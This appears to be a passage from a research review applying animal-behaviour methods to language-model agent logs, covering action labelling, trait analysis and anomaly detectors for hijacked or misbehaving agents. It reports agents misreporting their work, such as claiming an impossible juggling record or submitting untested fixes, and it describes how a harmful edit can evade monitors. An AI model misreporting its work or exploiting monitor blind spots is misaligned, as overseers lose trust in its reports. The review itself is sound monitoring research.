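An agent that repairs software also acts in sequence, but its record differs from a recording of movement in ways that affect the analysis:

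| Moving animal | Text-based agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Video frame | Step | Frames are evenly spaced in time, but steps are not |
| Posture | Logged state, such as the messages so far and the last tool result | Much of the state is text, with no obvious measure of distance |
| Anatomy | Available tools and permissions | An operator can change them in minutes |
| Tracking jitter | Wrong or missing action labels | An error changes the meaning of a step |
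| Individual animal | Model plus harness | The same model can have several harnesses |

An agent's steps vary in duration, so the usage of a behaviour can mean its share of steps or its share of time. If an agent reads ten files in ten seconds and then runs one test for an hour, reading accounts for ten of its eleven steps but almost none of its time. Researchers often merge consecutive repeats in animal data, where sixty frames of walking may be one walk. But three identical test runs by an agent are three separate decisions, and merging them would hide any loop the agent was stuck in.

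Labelling errors are also harder to correct than jitter. Keypoint-MoSeq can detect a misplaced keypoint because the rest of the body has not moved with it, but a mislabelled step has no neighbouring body parts to compare it with. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) sorted the actions of three software agents into eight categories and excluded the 8.3% that fitted none, including outputs that the agent AutoCodeRover could not parse. AutoCodeRover's failed runs contained many of these parsing errors, so excluding them removes behaviour that helps to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

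The last row of the table matters most for interpretation. RepairAgent, another of the three agents, has to run tests after every proposed fix. A transition matrix would show a strong link between fixing and testing, but the harness creates this link, so it is little evidence of the model's own tendencies. AutoCodeRover leaves testing out by design. Researchers therefore have to study the model and its harness together, and to separate their effects they must vary one while keeping the other fixed.

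### Why the movement rules do not carry over

MoSeq predicts each pose as a weighted sum of earlier poses plus a small random error. This makes sense for the height of a mouse's back, because 4.3 centimetres lies between 4.0 and 4.6. A software agent's actions are labels such as "read" and "test", which have no values between them. If a researcher numbered the labels read = 1, search = 2 and edit = 3, the model would treat searching as the average of reading and editing, and a different numbering would give different results.

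Giving each label its own column avoids the false order. Let *a*ₜ be a list with a 1 for the action taken at step *t* and a 0 for every other action. A movement rule that uses only the previous step is then:

*a*ₜ = *A* × *a*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Suppose "test" followed "edit" in 70% of cases and "read" followed it in the other 30%. The least-squares estimate of *A* then has 0.7 and 0.3 in the "test" and "read" rows of the "edit" column. These are the transition probabilities, so *A* is now a transition matrix. The bell-shaped error *e*ₜ also no longer fits, because an action either happens or does not.

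What remains is a Markov chain, which assigns a probability to a whole sequence of actions:

P(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = P(*a*₁) × ∏ P(*a*ₜ | *a*ₜ₋₁)

Researchers already use such models for animals whose behaviour they have reduced to discrete choices. The thesis *Innate Navigation* uses Markov chains to model the decisions of mice exploring a maze. Each chain predicts the next decision from either a fixed or a variable number of past decisions.

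Memory is a larger problem for language-model agents, because an error message from 20 steps ago can still be in the text that the model receives. A chain that uses only the previous step can't account for that message, but chains that use more steps need much more data. With eight action labels, a chain has 64 transition probabilities if it uses one previous step, 512 if it uses two and 4,096 if it uses three. The RepairAgent runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied averaged 34 steps and the AutoCodeRover runs only six, so even a one-step chain needs data from many runs.

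### Grouping steps into episodes

The harness already divides the record into steps, so segmentation means grouping those steps into longer episodes, such as finding a fault or repairing it. A hidden Markov model can do this if each hidden state represents a type of episode and has a probability for each action label instead of a typical pose.

Suppose a model has two types of episode:

| | Read | Search | Test | Edit |
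|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Repair | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In the model, each episode has a 0.9 chance of continuing at the next step. Suppose an agent reads, searches, tests, reads, edits, tests, edits and tests. The model places the border between diagnosis and repair just before the first edit. Testing is more common during repair, but treating the first test as a one-step repair would require switching to repair and back, which makes that explanation about 30 times less probable. The model therefore assigns the first test to diagnosis and the later ones to repair. The episode adds to each action label a guess about which activity the action belonged to.

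MoSeq's sticky prior also works here, since it applies only to the hidden states, not to the data they produce. It can again favour long episodes and let the data influence the number of episode types. But researchers need a new way to justify how sticky they make it. In mice, they could measure how quickly posture changed before fitting a model, whereas a sequence of labels has no equivalent speed. They could instead check the borders between episodes against information the model was not given, such as when the agent started work on a new part of the program.

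As with animals, a good fit would not show that diagnosis and repair are natural kinds, because the model would return two types even if the agent shifted gradually from reading to editing.

### What is easier with agents

The log records every message and tool call that passes through the harness, so none of these actions is hidden in the way that one part of a body can block the view of another. However, the log may not show what an action changed.

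Researchers can also restore a saved state and rerun the agent from there, changing one thing at a time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues similarly value simulated animals because researchers can manipulate the same network repeatedly or retrain it under altered conditions. An exact replay of a text-based agent also requires the same model version, the same tool results and control over the randomness in the model's output. Even without these, researchers can run the agent repeatedly from one state to see how much its behaviour varies by chance.

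Running many copies of an agent costs less than raising more mice. Han and colleagues looked for waiting behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, while their animal data came from eight mice. But a thousand runs of one agent are more like a thousand recordings of one mouse than recordings of a thousand mice. They give a precise estimate of that agent's repertoire but little evidence of how another model would behave.

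### What is harder with agents

A mouse's body changes little from one session to the next, but an operator can change an agent's tools or instructions between runs. If a new tool combines searching and editing, one behavioural unit may replace two, even though the model is the same. An instruction to test every edit could alter much of the transition matrix. A baseline from one set-up may therefore not apply to another, so researchers need to record the model version, instructions and tools with every run.

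Unlike mice, agents also describe their reasons for acting, and these descriptions can be misleading. Han and colleagues let ChatGPT-4, a much older model than those in use today, control the simulated mouse, though cost limited them to a few trials. The model wrote that it was "moving cautiously", yet it entered the arena with no apparent strategy and often behaved as recklessly as the agent trained by reinforcement learning. An observer who labelled its behaviour from the text alone would have wrongly recorded it as cautious.

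Bouzenia and Pradel compared agents' stated reasoning with their actions in 120 runs. Depending on the agent, 1.4% to 3.7% of actions did not match the preceding thought. In one run, RepairAgent had a correct fix by its sixth step and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead, and the confusion lasted until step 38. Mismatches occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and one of its ten successful runs. This may be partly because the failed runs were nearly twice as long, which left more chances for a mismatch.

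Researchers can use a log to find where an agent's actions differ from what it said it would do, but even when the two match, the stated reason may not have caused the action. For example, an agent might write that it needs to check a test and then open the test file, when it would have opened the file anyway. To test this, researchers can restore the state just before the action, replace the stated reason with a different one, and run that step many times. If the agent opens the file as often as it does with the original reason, that reason probably had little influence on the choice.

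## Repertoires built from language-model agents

To build a repertoire from an agent's logs, researchers need an action label for every step. They choose a set of labels, then have people or a language model apply it to what may be hundreds of thousands of steps. The choice of labels and the choice of who applies them both limit what the repertoire can show.

### Categories from research papers

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to create a shared vocabulary for describing the behaviour of all kinds of agents. They based their list of categories, Act-ONOMY, on what researchers write about agents. A language model extracted 780 sentences describing agent behaviour from 35 papers. The team set aside 116 for testing and dropped 99 from off-topic papers, leaving 565 sentences from 20 papers.

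The first categories came from an existing theory of how language agents work. For each sentence, a language model suggested either an existing category or a new one, and six researchers accepted, renamed or rejected its suggestions. The final set of categories has three levels, with 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. The ten actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or other agents), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. For example, "executing" includes the sub-action "terminating", which has a leaf category for ending a run by submitting the work.

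Ethologists normally watch an animal before drawing up its ethogram. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and leave out what they actually do. Their own counts are consistent with this. In a larger collection of 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, 10.8% were about reflecting, in which the agent examines its own earlier work. In the logs of three agents, reflecting made up 0.8% to 4.7% of the labelled phrases. These three agents may reflect unusually little, but it's also likely that researchers write about reflection more often than agents do it.

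### How reliably people and models apply the labels

After a warm-up, two of the researchers labelled 15 sentences separately and reached moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 for actions. They spent about an hour and a half discussing unclear definitions, wrote rules for borderline cases and then labelled 20 new sentences, after which kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. With 20 sentences, one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by about 0.06. The sentences also came from papers, where an author had already summarised the behaviour, so they were much tidier than an agent's log.

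Gao and colleagues therefore also tested the labels on phrases from real trajectories. The three models in these tests were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Comparison | Material | Action | Sub-action | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 sentences from papers | 0.87 | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Two people | 90 phrases from logs | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person with each model | 36 phrases from logs | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
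| All three models | 523 phrases from logs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

People can apply the ten actions to logs fairly consistently, but not the 120 leaf categories. Two people chose the same leaf for only 30% of the phrases. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did at this level, though on a different set of phrases. Altmann's warning about observers who agree also applies to the models, because models trained on similar text may interpret logs in the same way. The 523 phrases included only those that all three models had picked out, so the figures don't count disagreements about which parts of a log show a behaviour.

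A stricter check gave much worse results. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, apply Act-ONOMY to 947,383 steps. A person then labelled 56 of the steps without being limited to the phrases the model had chosen. For each step, the researchers compared which of the ten actions the person and the model had found at least once. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and below zero, or worse than chance, for evaluating. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. The person also found 13 steps that involved memory, where the model found none.

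Labelling errors do less harm if they affect all agents equally. If the labeller finds planning twice as often as a person would in every agent's log, the agent with the most planning will still rank first. But the errors could depend on an agent's style. A labeller that counts "let me look at the next file" as planning will make an agent that writes such remarks seem to plan more than one that opens the same files without comment.

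### Comparing software agents

Gao and colleagues used a language model to label 100 runs from each of three agents. SWE-Agent and HyperAgent were trying to fix reported problems in software, and AG2 was solving mathematical word problems. SWE-Agent's most common action was executing, which made up 29.5% of its labelled phrases, compared with 17.3% of HyperAgent's. HyperAgent's most common action was reasoning, at 24.0%, compared with 15.7% for SWE-Agent.

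These profiles were repeatable. The researchers drew separate sets of 25 runs from the same agent 2,000 times and compared their profiles using the Jensen-Shannon distance. The median distance between two sets from the same agent ranged from 0.060 to 0.069, while distances between different agents ranged from 0.149 to 0.244. The ranking of the actions also changed little when a different model did the labelling.

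The reason the two software agents differ is less clear. They worked on different samples of problems, and HyperAgent divides its work among several agents. None of the 100 problems in the HyperAgent sample appears on the list of problems it solved, so its profile describes failed attempts. Failure may increase the share of reasoning. When the researchers compared two SWE-Agent runs in detail, reasoning accounted for 9 of 33 labels in the successful run and 22 of 53 in the failed one, where the agent hit several dead ends.

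The percentages also depend on how much an agent writes. Suppose two agents run the same ten commands, but one writes one labelled thought before each command and the other writes three. Executing makes up 50% of the first agent's labels and 25% of the second's.

At the end of the failed SWE-Agent run, the agent wrote that it should test its changes, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the work anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for this potentially useful pattern in 32 runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. Identifying the pattern also depends on leaf labels, the level at which people agree least. The top-level label "reflecting" provided better evidence. It made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs, compared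 with 2.8% in successful ones. Over whole runs, the shares were almost the same, so a profile that ignores when actions occur would miss the difference.

Bouzenia and Pradel paid more attention to the order of actions. Their eight categories describe the work of fixing software: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They categorised known tools automatically and labelled the remaining actions by hand, then counted every sequence of four consecutive actions in 120 runs. In its successful runs, RepairAgent often alternated between proposing a fix and exploring or explaining, while its failed runs contained more unbroken series of fixes. OpenHands, another agent, spent more of its failed runs in repeated cycles of searching and exploring.

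They also checked each pair of consecutive actions for exact repetition. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of pairs were repetitions, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. This does not show that repetition causes failure, because an agent that cannot solve a problem has to keep trying something and may repeat actions as a result.

AutoCodeRover's 40 runs are short and contain only about 120 sequences of four, out of 4,096 possible. A sequence that is rare in these runs is therefore not necessarily unusual for the agent.

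### Thirteen agents on an island

The agents in these studies all had a task, and the task explains much of their behaviour. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied an agent without an assigned task. They used the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and gave it a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, named Eko, received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored but gave it no goal. If it stopped, an automatic message asked it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do.

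Thirteen copies started from identical conditions and ran separately for 30 hours. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the conversation, but each agent kept the notes and programs it had written.

Cloos and colleagues first watched replays, as an ethologist would, and listed the activities that recurred. The list has 20 named activities in five categories (building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments), plus an "other" option in each. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided each hour's transcript into stretches and gave each stretch one label, either from this list or for resting, working on files, or time when the model was unavailable.

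The rules for this labelling affect the results much as stickiness does in MoSeq. The model merged any stretch shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring activity, so a two-minute game in the middle of an hour of building would disappear. Some categories also overlap. A "drawing" is a flat pattern or picture on the ground, and a "mandala" is a circular or symmetrical ground pattern. A clock face made of twelve cubes fits both, and only the instruction to prefer the more specific label favours "mandala".

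The timelines differed greatly between agents. Eight of the 13 reached the highest point on the island, one of them in the second hour and another only in the thirtieth. Four built towers of at least ten blocks. Agent 9 tested how far a block flies when thrown in mid-jump, improvised basketball and bowling, and later laid out constellations. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

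One possible reason appears in Agent 12's notes. The agent had recorded as verified that jumping lifts it only about two centimetres, and had concluded that "climbing is a dead end". Other agents climbed regularly by combining a jump with a move. Because Agent 12 reread its notes every hour, this mistaken conclusion could shape its repertoire for the rest of the run. Agents with the same model, tools and instructions can therefore develop different habits if they keep a memory, so a baseline recorded from one agent may not suit another.

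The researchers did not report how well the timeline labels agreed with a person's, and the labeller was the same model as the agents it was labelling. It also read the agents' words, which can mislead, alongside their actions. Agent 10 once reported juggling two blocks for 50 cycles without a drop. All 50 cycles had taken 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent had been grabbing each block again just after letting go of it. It noticed this itself and cancelled the record, but a labeller that relied on the first report would have recorded juggling that never happened.

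The simulator records the position of the agent and every object throughout the run, which provides an independent check. Cloos and colleagues used this record to confirm that the eight agents whose notes described reaching the highest point had been there. They could check towers and ground patterns in the same way. "Experiment" is harder to check, because their definition requires the agent to state a hypothesis, which appears only in its words.

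Cloos and colleagues also counted how many different labels each agent accumulated over time, and compared models. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had much narrower repertoires than the Claude agents, although the harness changed along with the model. In five further Claude runs, removing the description of Eko as curious and simplifying the instructions did not clearly change the range of activities. They caution that a fixed list of labels limits how much diversity this count can show. For example, an agent that invented ten new sports would get the label "other sport" for all of them.

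### Turning labels into traits

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a model keeps the same habits when its task and harness change. For their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), they started with 345,667 public trajectories. They removed unsuitable runs, such as very short ones, kept only models that had attempted at least two kinds of task, and took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses, covering 12 kinds of task.

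They summarised each run in 318 numerical features. Of these, 211 came from the Act-ONOMY labels, including the share of each action, how often one action followed another, and whether an action came early or late in the run. The other 107 described the agent's language, such as how often it used "we" or words expressing certainty.

The next step was to remove the effects of the task and the harness. For each feature *y*, they fitted this equation to all the runs:

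*y* = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + *e*

Here μ is a constant, α, β and γ are the effects of the task, harness and model, and *e* is whatever remains. They then subtracted the task and harness effects. Suppose one harness tells agents to write plans, which raises the share of planning by 0.10. A model with a share of 0.35 in that harness has an adjusted share of 0.25, below that of a model with 0.30 in a harness with no such effect.

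The equation needs the model term even though the researchers wanted to remove only the other two. Without it, if one model produced most of a harness's runs, the calculation would count that model's typical behaviour as an effect of the harness and subtract it. The researchers also discarded harnesses that had run only one model, because the effects of model and harness cannot be separated in those cases.

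This adjustment assumes that the effects are additive. If one model follows an instruction to plan and another ignores it, the harness has a different effect on each, and subtracting the average effect will be wrong for both.

The features then had to pass three filters:

| Filter | What the feature must do | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Give similar averages in two halves of a model's runs on one kind of task | 0.7 | 179 |
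| Consistency | Rank models similarly on different kinds of task | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discrimination | Differ between models, relative to the variation between runs of one model | 0.10 | 79 |

To measure stability, the researchers split the runs at random and calculated the correlation *r* between the two halves' averages. An average over half the runs is less reliable than one over all of them, so the researchers corrected *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). An *r* of 0.54 is just enough to pass. To measure consistency, they took the average correlation between pairs of tasks. The threshold of 0.3 comes from research on human personality, where correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed this.

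The score for discrimination is the share of the remaining variation that lies between models:

ICC = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(within)]

ICC stands for intraclass correlation, and the two σ² terms are the variance between models and the variance between runs of the same model. A threshold of 0.10 is low, and even the share of planning, one of the better features, had an ICC of only 0.24, so about three-quarters of its variation was between runs of the same model. These features describe a model's average over many runs much better than they identify which model produced a single run.

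Many of the 79 surviving features rise and fall together. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. Zhao and colleagues kept a factor only if it was stronger than the corresponding factor in 95% of 500 sets of random numbers. They analysed the two types of feature separately and found two factors in the 31 action features and four in the 48 language features:

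| Factor | What a high score means | Models with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
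| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, often with enthusiasm | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

The researchers left out each kind of task in turn and repeated the whole analysis, and they found two action factors every time, with almost the same make-up. The language factors varied more, particularly "absolutist". But every repetition used the same action labels, so this test cannot reveal labelling errors.

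Those errors matter because 20 of the 31 action features involve planning or reasoning, which GPT-OSS-120B labelled about twice as often as the person did. "Planful" may therefore measure a real and stable difference between models that is not quite a difference in planning. The score also depends on how much of a model's reasoning appears in the log, so a model that plans at length in hidden text would score low.

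The features also overlap by construction. Suppose a model plans in 90% of its steps, in no particular order. Planning will then follow reasoning, executing, evaluating and every other action 90% of the time. For another model that plans in 30% of its steps, all of these transition rates will be 30%. Factor analysis would find a strong "planful" factor in such data, even though the order of the steps carried no information.

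### Traits and self-reports

Zhao and colleagues also compared the factors with the models' answers to the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire that measures five broad traits of human personality. They paired each trait with the factors that seemed closest in meaning, such as extraversion with "energetic" and conscientiousness with "planful". None of the pairs correlated significantly. The correlation between extraversion and "energetic" was 0.07. The strongest correlation, between agreeableness and "responsible", was 0.20 in the wrong direction. In people, self-reported traits and matching behaviour correlate at about 0.30.

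The researchers interpret this as a gap between what models report about themselves and what they do. It could also mean that the paired measures don't capture the same thing. A conscientious person makes plans and follows them through, but "planful" measures only how often a model states a plan. "Responsible" mostly measures polite and cooperative wording, and a model can be polite while doing careless work. Names that followed the ethologist's rule of describing a behaviour's form would be more like "states plans often" and "uses 'we' often", and nobody would expect those to match a personality questionnaire closely.

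"Planful" was the only factor that correlated positively with task success (0.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps models succeed, but newer models are also more planful, and they may succeed more often for other reasons. Researchers could settle this experimentally by instructing the same model to state more or fewer plans.

### Discovered units and chosen categories

MoSeq receives unlabelled movement and returns its own units. None of these studies does the equivalent with an agent's log:

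| Study | Source of the categories | Labeller | What comes from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sentences in papers, reviewed by researchers | Language models | How often each category occurs |
| Cloos and colleagues | Researchers watching replays | Claude Opus 4.7 | When each activity starts and ends |
| Zhao and colleagues | Act-ONOMY | GPT-OSS-120B | Which features vary together across models |
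| Bouzenia and Pradel | Researchers inspecting trajectories | Researchers, helped by software | Which sequences of four actions recur |

The recurring sequences found by Bouzenia and Pradel come closest to discovered units, since nobody listed them in advance. But people chose the labels that make up the sequences, and the researchers fixed the length at four after trying four, five and six. The six factors also came from the data, but a factor is a property of a model, not a piece of behaviour that starts and stops. In the island study, people found the activities by watching agents, which is how ethologists have always built ethograms. This is a form of discovery, but it is limited to what a person notices.

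Most of the checks concern repeatability, and as with animals, a category can be repeatable without being a natural kind. For example, the frequency of "we" in a model's writing passed all three of Zhao and colleagues' filters and had the highest ICC of any feature, 0.49. It reliably distinguishes models, but writing "we" is not a unit of behaviour in the sense that a rear or a groom might be.

The best evidence that a behavioural unit is more than a label comes from the island, where several agents had learned that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from one agent's notes and asked it to build as many five-block towers as it could. Over five attempts, its average fell from six towers to two, the most that the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on three other tasks did not change. The technique therefore has an identifiable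 cause that can be removed without affecting the other abilities tested. On Khalidi's account of natural kinds, a causal role of this sort counts in favour of treating the technique as a real kind.

The result applies to only a few techniques. The researchers edited the notes of three agents they had selected, and removing a technique did not always have such a narrow effect. When they erased another agent's knowledge of throwing in mid-jump, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point, but it became better at getting objects up there by other means. The edits also did not test the activity labels. An agent's notes might contain one method for laying out cubes that it used for drawings, mandalas and letters, and these would then be separate activities only in the researchers' list.

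To test whether the order of an agent's actions helps distinguish models, researchers could shuffle the steps within each run. This preserves the share of each action but destroys the sequence. If transition features separated models just as well after shuffling, they would contain no more information than a count of actions. The shuffled runs would be the counterpart of the artificial recordings that MoSeq's developers used to check whether their program detects syllables that aren't there.

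Another test would compare Act-ONOMY with a much cruder set of categories, such as the name of the tool used at each step, by measuring how well each predicts the agent's next tool call in runs from a new harness. Categories that reflect real divisions in behaviour should predict better than tool names. If Act-ONOMY's categories don't, "planning" and "reflecting" may still help people read a log, but there would be little reason to treat them as units of the agent's behaviour.

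## Turning a repertoire into an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector compares new behaviour with a baseline repertoire recorded under conditions taken as normal, and raises an alert when the two differ too much. The animal studies mostly compared groups, but a company that deploys agents has to judge one run at a time, sometimes from only a few steps. The detector measures only how unusual a run is, so a person still has to decide whether it was harmful.

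### From baseline to alert

To build a detector from an agent's repertoire, a team would take six steps:

1. Record runs in which the agent does its ordinary work, with the same model, tools and instructions that it will have later. Someone has to check these runs, because the detector will treat any misconduct in them as normal.
2. Give every step an action label.
3. Count how often each label occurs and how often each one follows each other one, then convert the counts into probabilities.
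4. Label each new run in the same way and calculate its scores.
5. Set a threshold for each score, using normal runs that played no part in step 3.
6. Send any run above a threshold to a person, along with its log and the steps that raised the score most.

If the threshold flags 1% of normal runs, an operator with 5,000 runs a day would have to read about 50 falsely flagged runs daily. Using three scores, each with its own 1% threshold, could triple that number.

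*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold comes from successful runs kept out of training. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores of the training runs. This is riskier because a model usually fits its training runs better than new ones, so the threshold may be too low and cause more false alerts than intended.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) considers detectors that score each run after it finishes and send suspicious runs to an analyst. Such a detector can reveal that an attacker took control of an agent, but it cannot undo what the agent did. Preventing harm requires a check before each tool call, when less of the run is available to judge.

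### Three scores

The surprise of a transition is the negative logarithm of its baseline probability, so rare transitions have high surprise. For a run of *n* steps with action labels *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the average surprise is:

*S* = −[1 / (*n* − 1)] × ∑ ln P(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. If normal runs follow the baseline transition matrix, their average score over many steps is the matrix's entropy rate.

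A transition that never occurred in the baseline would have infinite surprise. To avoid this, researchers can add one to the count of every possible transition. Suppose an agent with four labels took 96 steps directly after a test, and none was a network request. The estimated probability of a network request after a test becomes 1/100 instead of zero, and its surprise is 4.6 nats. Small counts also make the score unreliable. If the true probability of a transition is 0.05, a baseline with 100 opportunities could easily contain three cases or eight, giving a surprise of 3.5 or 2.5 nats.

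The next score measures how far the run's usage differs from the baseline. If *q*ᵢ is the share of the run's steps with label *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the baseline share, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is:

*D* = ∑ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

This score can catch a run that average surprise would miss. For example, an agent stuck in a loop may repeat one common transition, which makes its run less surprising than a normal one. The mice that smelled a fox also became more predictable, so a detector that flags only high surprise can miss real changes in behaviour.

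The last score is the share of steps that fit no known unit:

*U* = *m* / *n*

Here *m* is the number of steps that the labeller could not assign to any unit, such as calls to an unlisted tool when the categories are hand-made, or steps too far from every cluster when the units are clusters. The labeller must be able to reject a step, because if it always assigned the nearest known unit, as MoSeq does, *U* would be zero for every run.

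Averages can hide a single important step in a long run, so a detector may also need to score steps individually. *CENTRY* (2026) illustrates this with a medical assistant that usually answers questions about drug interactions cautiously. The model assigns a 4% probability to a confident answer that cites no source and recommends no further review, so such an answer has a surprise of 3.22 nats, above the example's threshold of 2.5. The score does not depend on whether the answer is medically correct.

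### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent's steps have four possible labels: R (read), E (edit), T (test) and N (network request). The baseline gives these probabilities:

| Transition | Probability | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| R to R | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| R to E | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| R to N | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| E to T | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| T to E | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| N to N | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| N to R | 0.70 | 0.36 |

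The five transitions in the run R R E T E T have an average surprise of (0.69 + 1.20 + 0.73 + 0.80 + 0.73) / 5, or 0.83 nats. Those in the run R N N N R N average (3.00 + 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.36 + 3.00) / 5, or 2.19 nats.

Suppose also that the baseline consists of 40% reading, 30% editing, 26% testing and 4% network requests. The complete scores are then:

| Run | Average surprise | Usage divergence | Steps with no known unit |
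|---|---|---|---|
| R R E T E T | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0 |
| R N N N R N | 2.19 | 1.81 | 0 |

If the threshold for average surprise were, say, 1.8 nats, the detector would flag only R N N N R N. But this run may be harmless research. The agent might have read an error message, opened three pages of a software library's documentation, reread its own code and then checked one more page. The score is high because the baseline tasks rarely required documentation. An analyst who opened the log could quickly see what the agent was doing.

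Suppose the first edit in the run R R E T E T deletes the line that checks whether a user has permission to erase records, and the tests pass because none of them covers that check. The run has the same labels as a harmless routine repair, so all three scores are the same too, and no threshold can separate the two runs.

A separate label for edits to security code would help with this case, but only if someone had thought of it in advance. More labels also need more data. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request or from something a tool returned, and whether that source was trusted. It could distinguish an email to an address the user supplied from one to an address planted on a web page, even though both have the same action label.

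In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much the text of tool calls and responses helps to detect attacks. Detectors that used tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments reached an AUROC of about 0.64, while detectors that used the text of the arguments and responses reached about 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, all the attacked runs came from one model and the normal runs came from eight, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell models apart.

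### Rare behaviour can be good behaviour

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) includes a real transition matrix much like the invented one. It sorts 3,015 steps from 347 runs of one agent system into exploring, executing, planning and verifying. Executing steps, such as writing a file or running a command, led directly to verifying only 2.1% of the time. That transition has a surprise of 3.9 nats, higher than that of a network request after reading in the invented example. A detector built on this baseline would therefore give a high anomaly score to an agent that checked its work right after an executing step.

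All 20 tasks in which verification directly followed execution succeeded, compared with 92.5% of tasks overall. With so few tasks, this could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to treat the transition as a warning sign. The only three-step pattern that Deng found significantly linked to failure was planning, exploring and planning again. Of the 42 tasks in which it occurred, 83.3% succeeded. Exploring was followed by planning 19.6% of the time, so that part of the pattern was not rare.

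Deng's data also show how a baseline can mix different conditions. Partway through the recording, Deng switched on a program that sent the agent corrective messages, such as a warning that it had explored for too long. The matrix combines 101 runs from before this change with 246 from after it, so it may describe neither condition accurately. Deng proposes anomaly detection on such sequences as future work.

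### Learning the permitted order of steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns which tool calls may follow one another and under what conditions. One of the test agents helps patients find the right hospital department. It identifies a patient's symptoms, chooses departments and collects a checklist from each. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. A detector that memorised whole runs would treat the two orders as different behaviours.

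TraceAegis avoids this by arranging the tools in levels. Tools that appear in either order share a level, and TraceAegis splits each run into shorter paths through the levels, called execution units. The patient's run becomes one path to orthopaedics and another to psychiatry. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each type of unit occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. To check a new run, TraceAegis first looks for execution units that never occurred in the baseline. If it finds none, it checks whether the conditions for each unit hold. The second check can catch a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

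The researchers tested TraceAegis on this hospital agent and on one that handles company purchases, generating 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of tool calls, and half had a familiar order but the wrong contents. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had F1 scores of 0.97 for the hospital agent and 0.93 for the purchasing agent, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Of the hospital agent's 150 abnormal runs with a familiar order, TraceAegis caught 148 and the model alone caught 113.

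The execution units contributed more than the written conditions. The F1 score for the hospital agent fell from 0.97 to 0.76 without the hierarchy that produces the units, and to 0.91 without the conditions. Dividing behaviour into suitable pieces therefore seems to matter a great deal for agents with a fixed workflow. It would probably help less with the coding agent in the worked example, because editing and testing often occur in either order and so would share a level.

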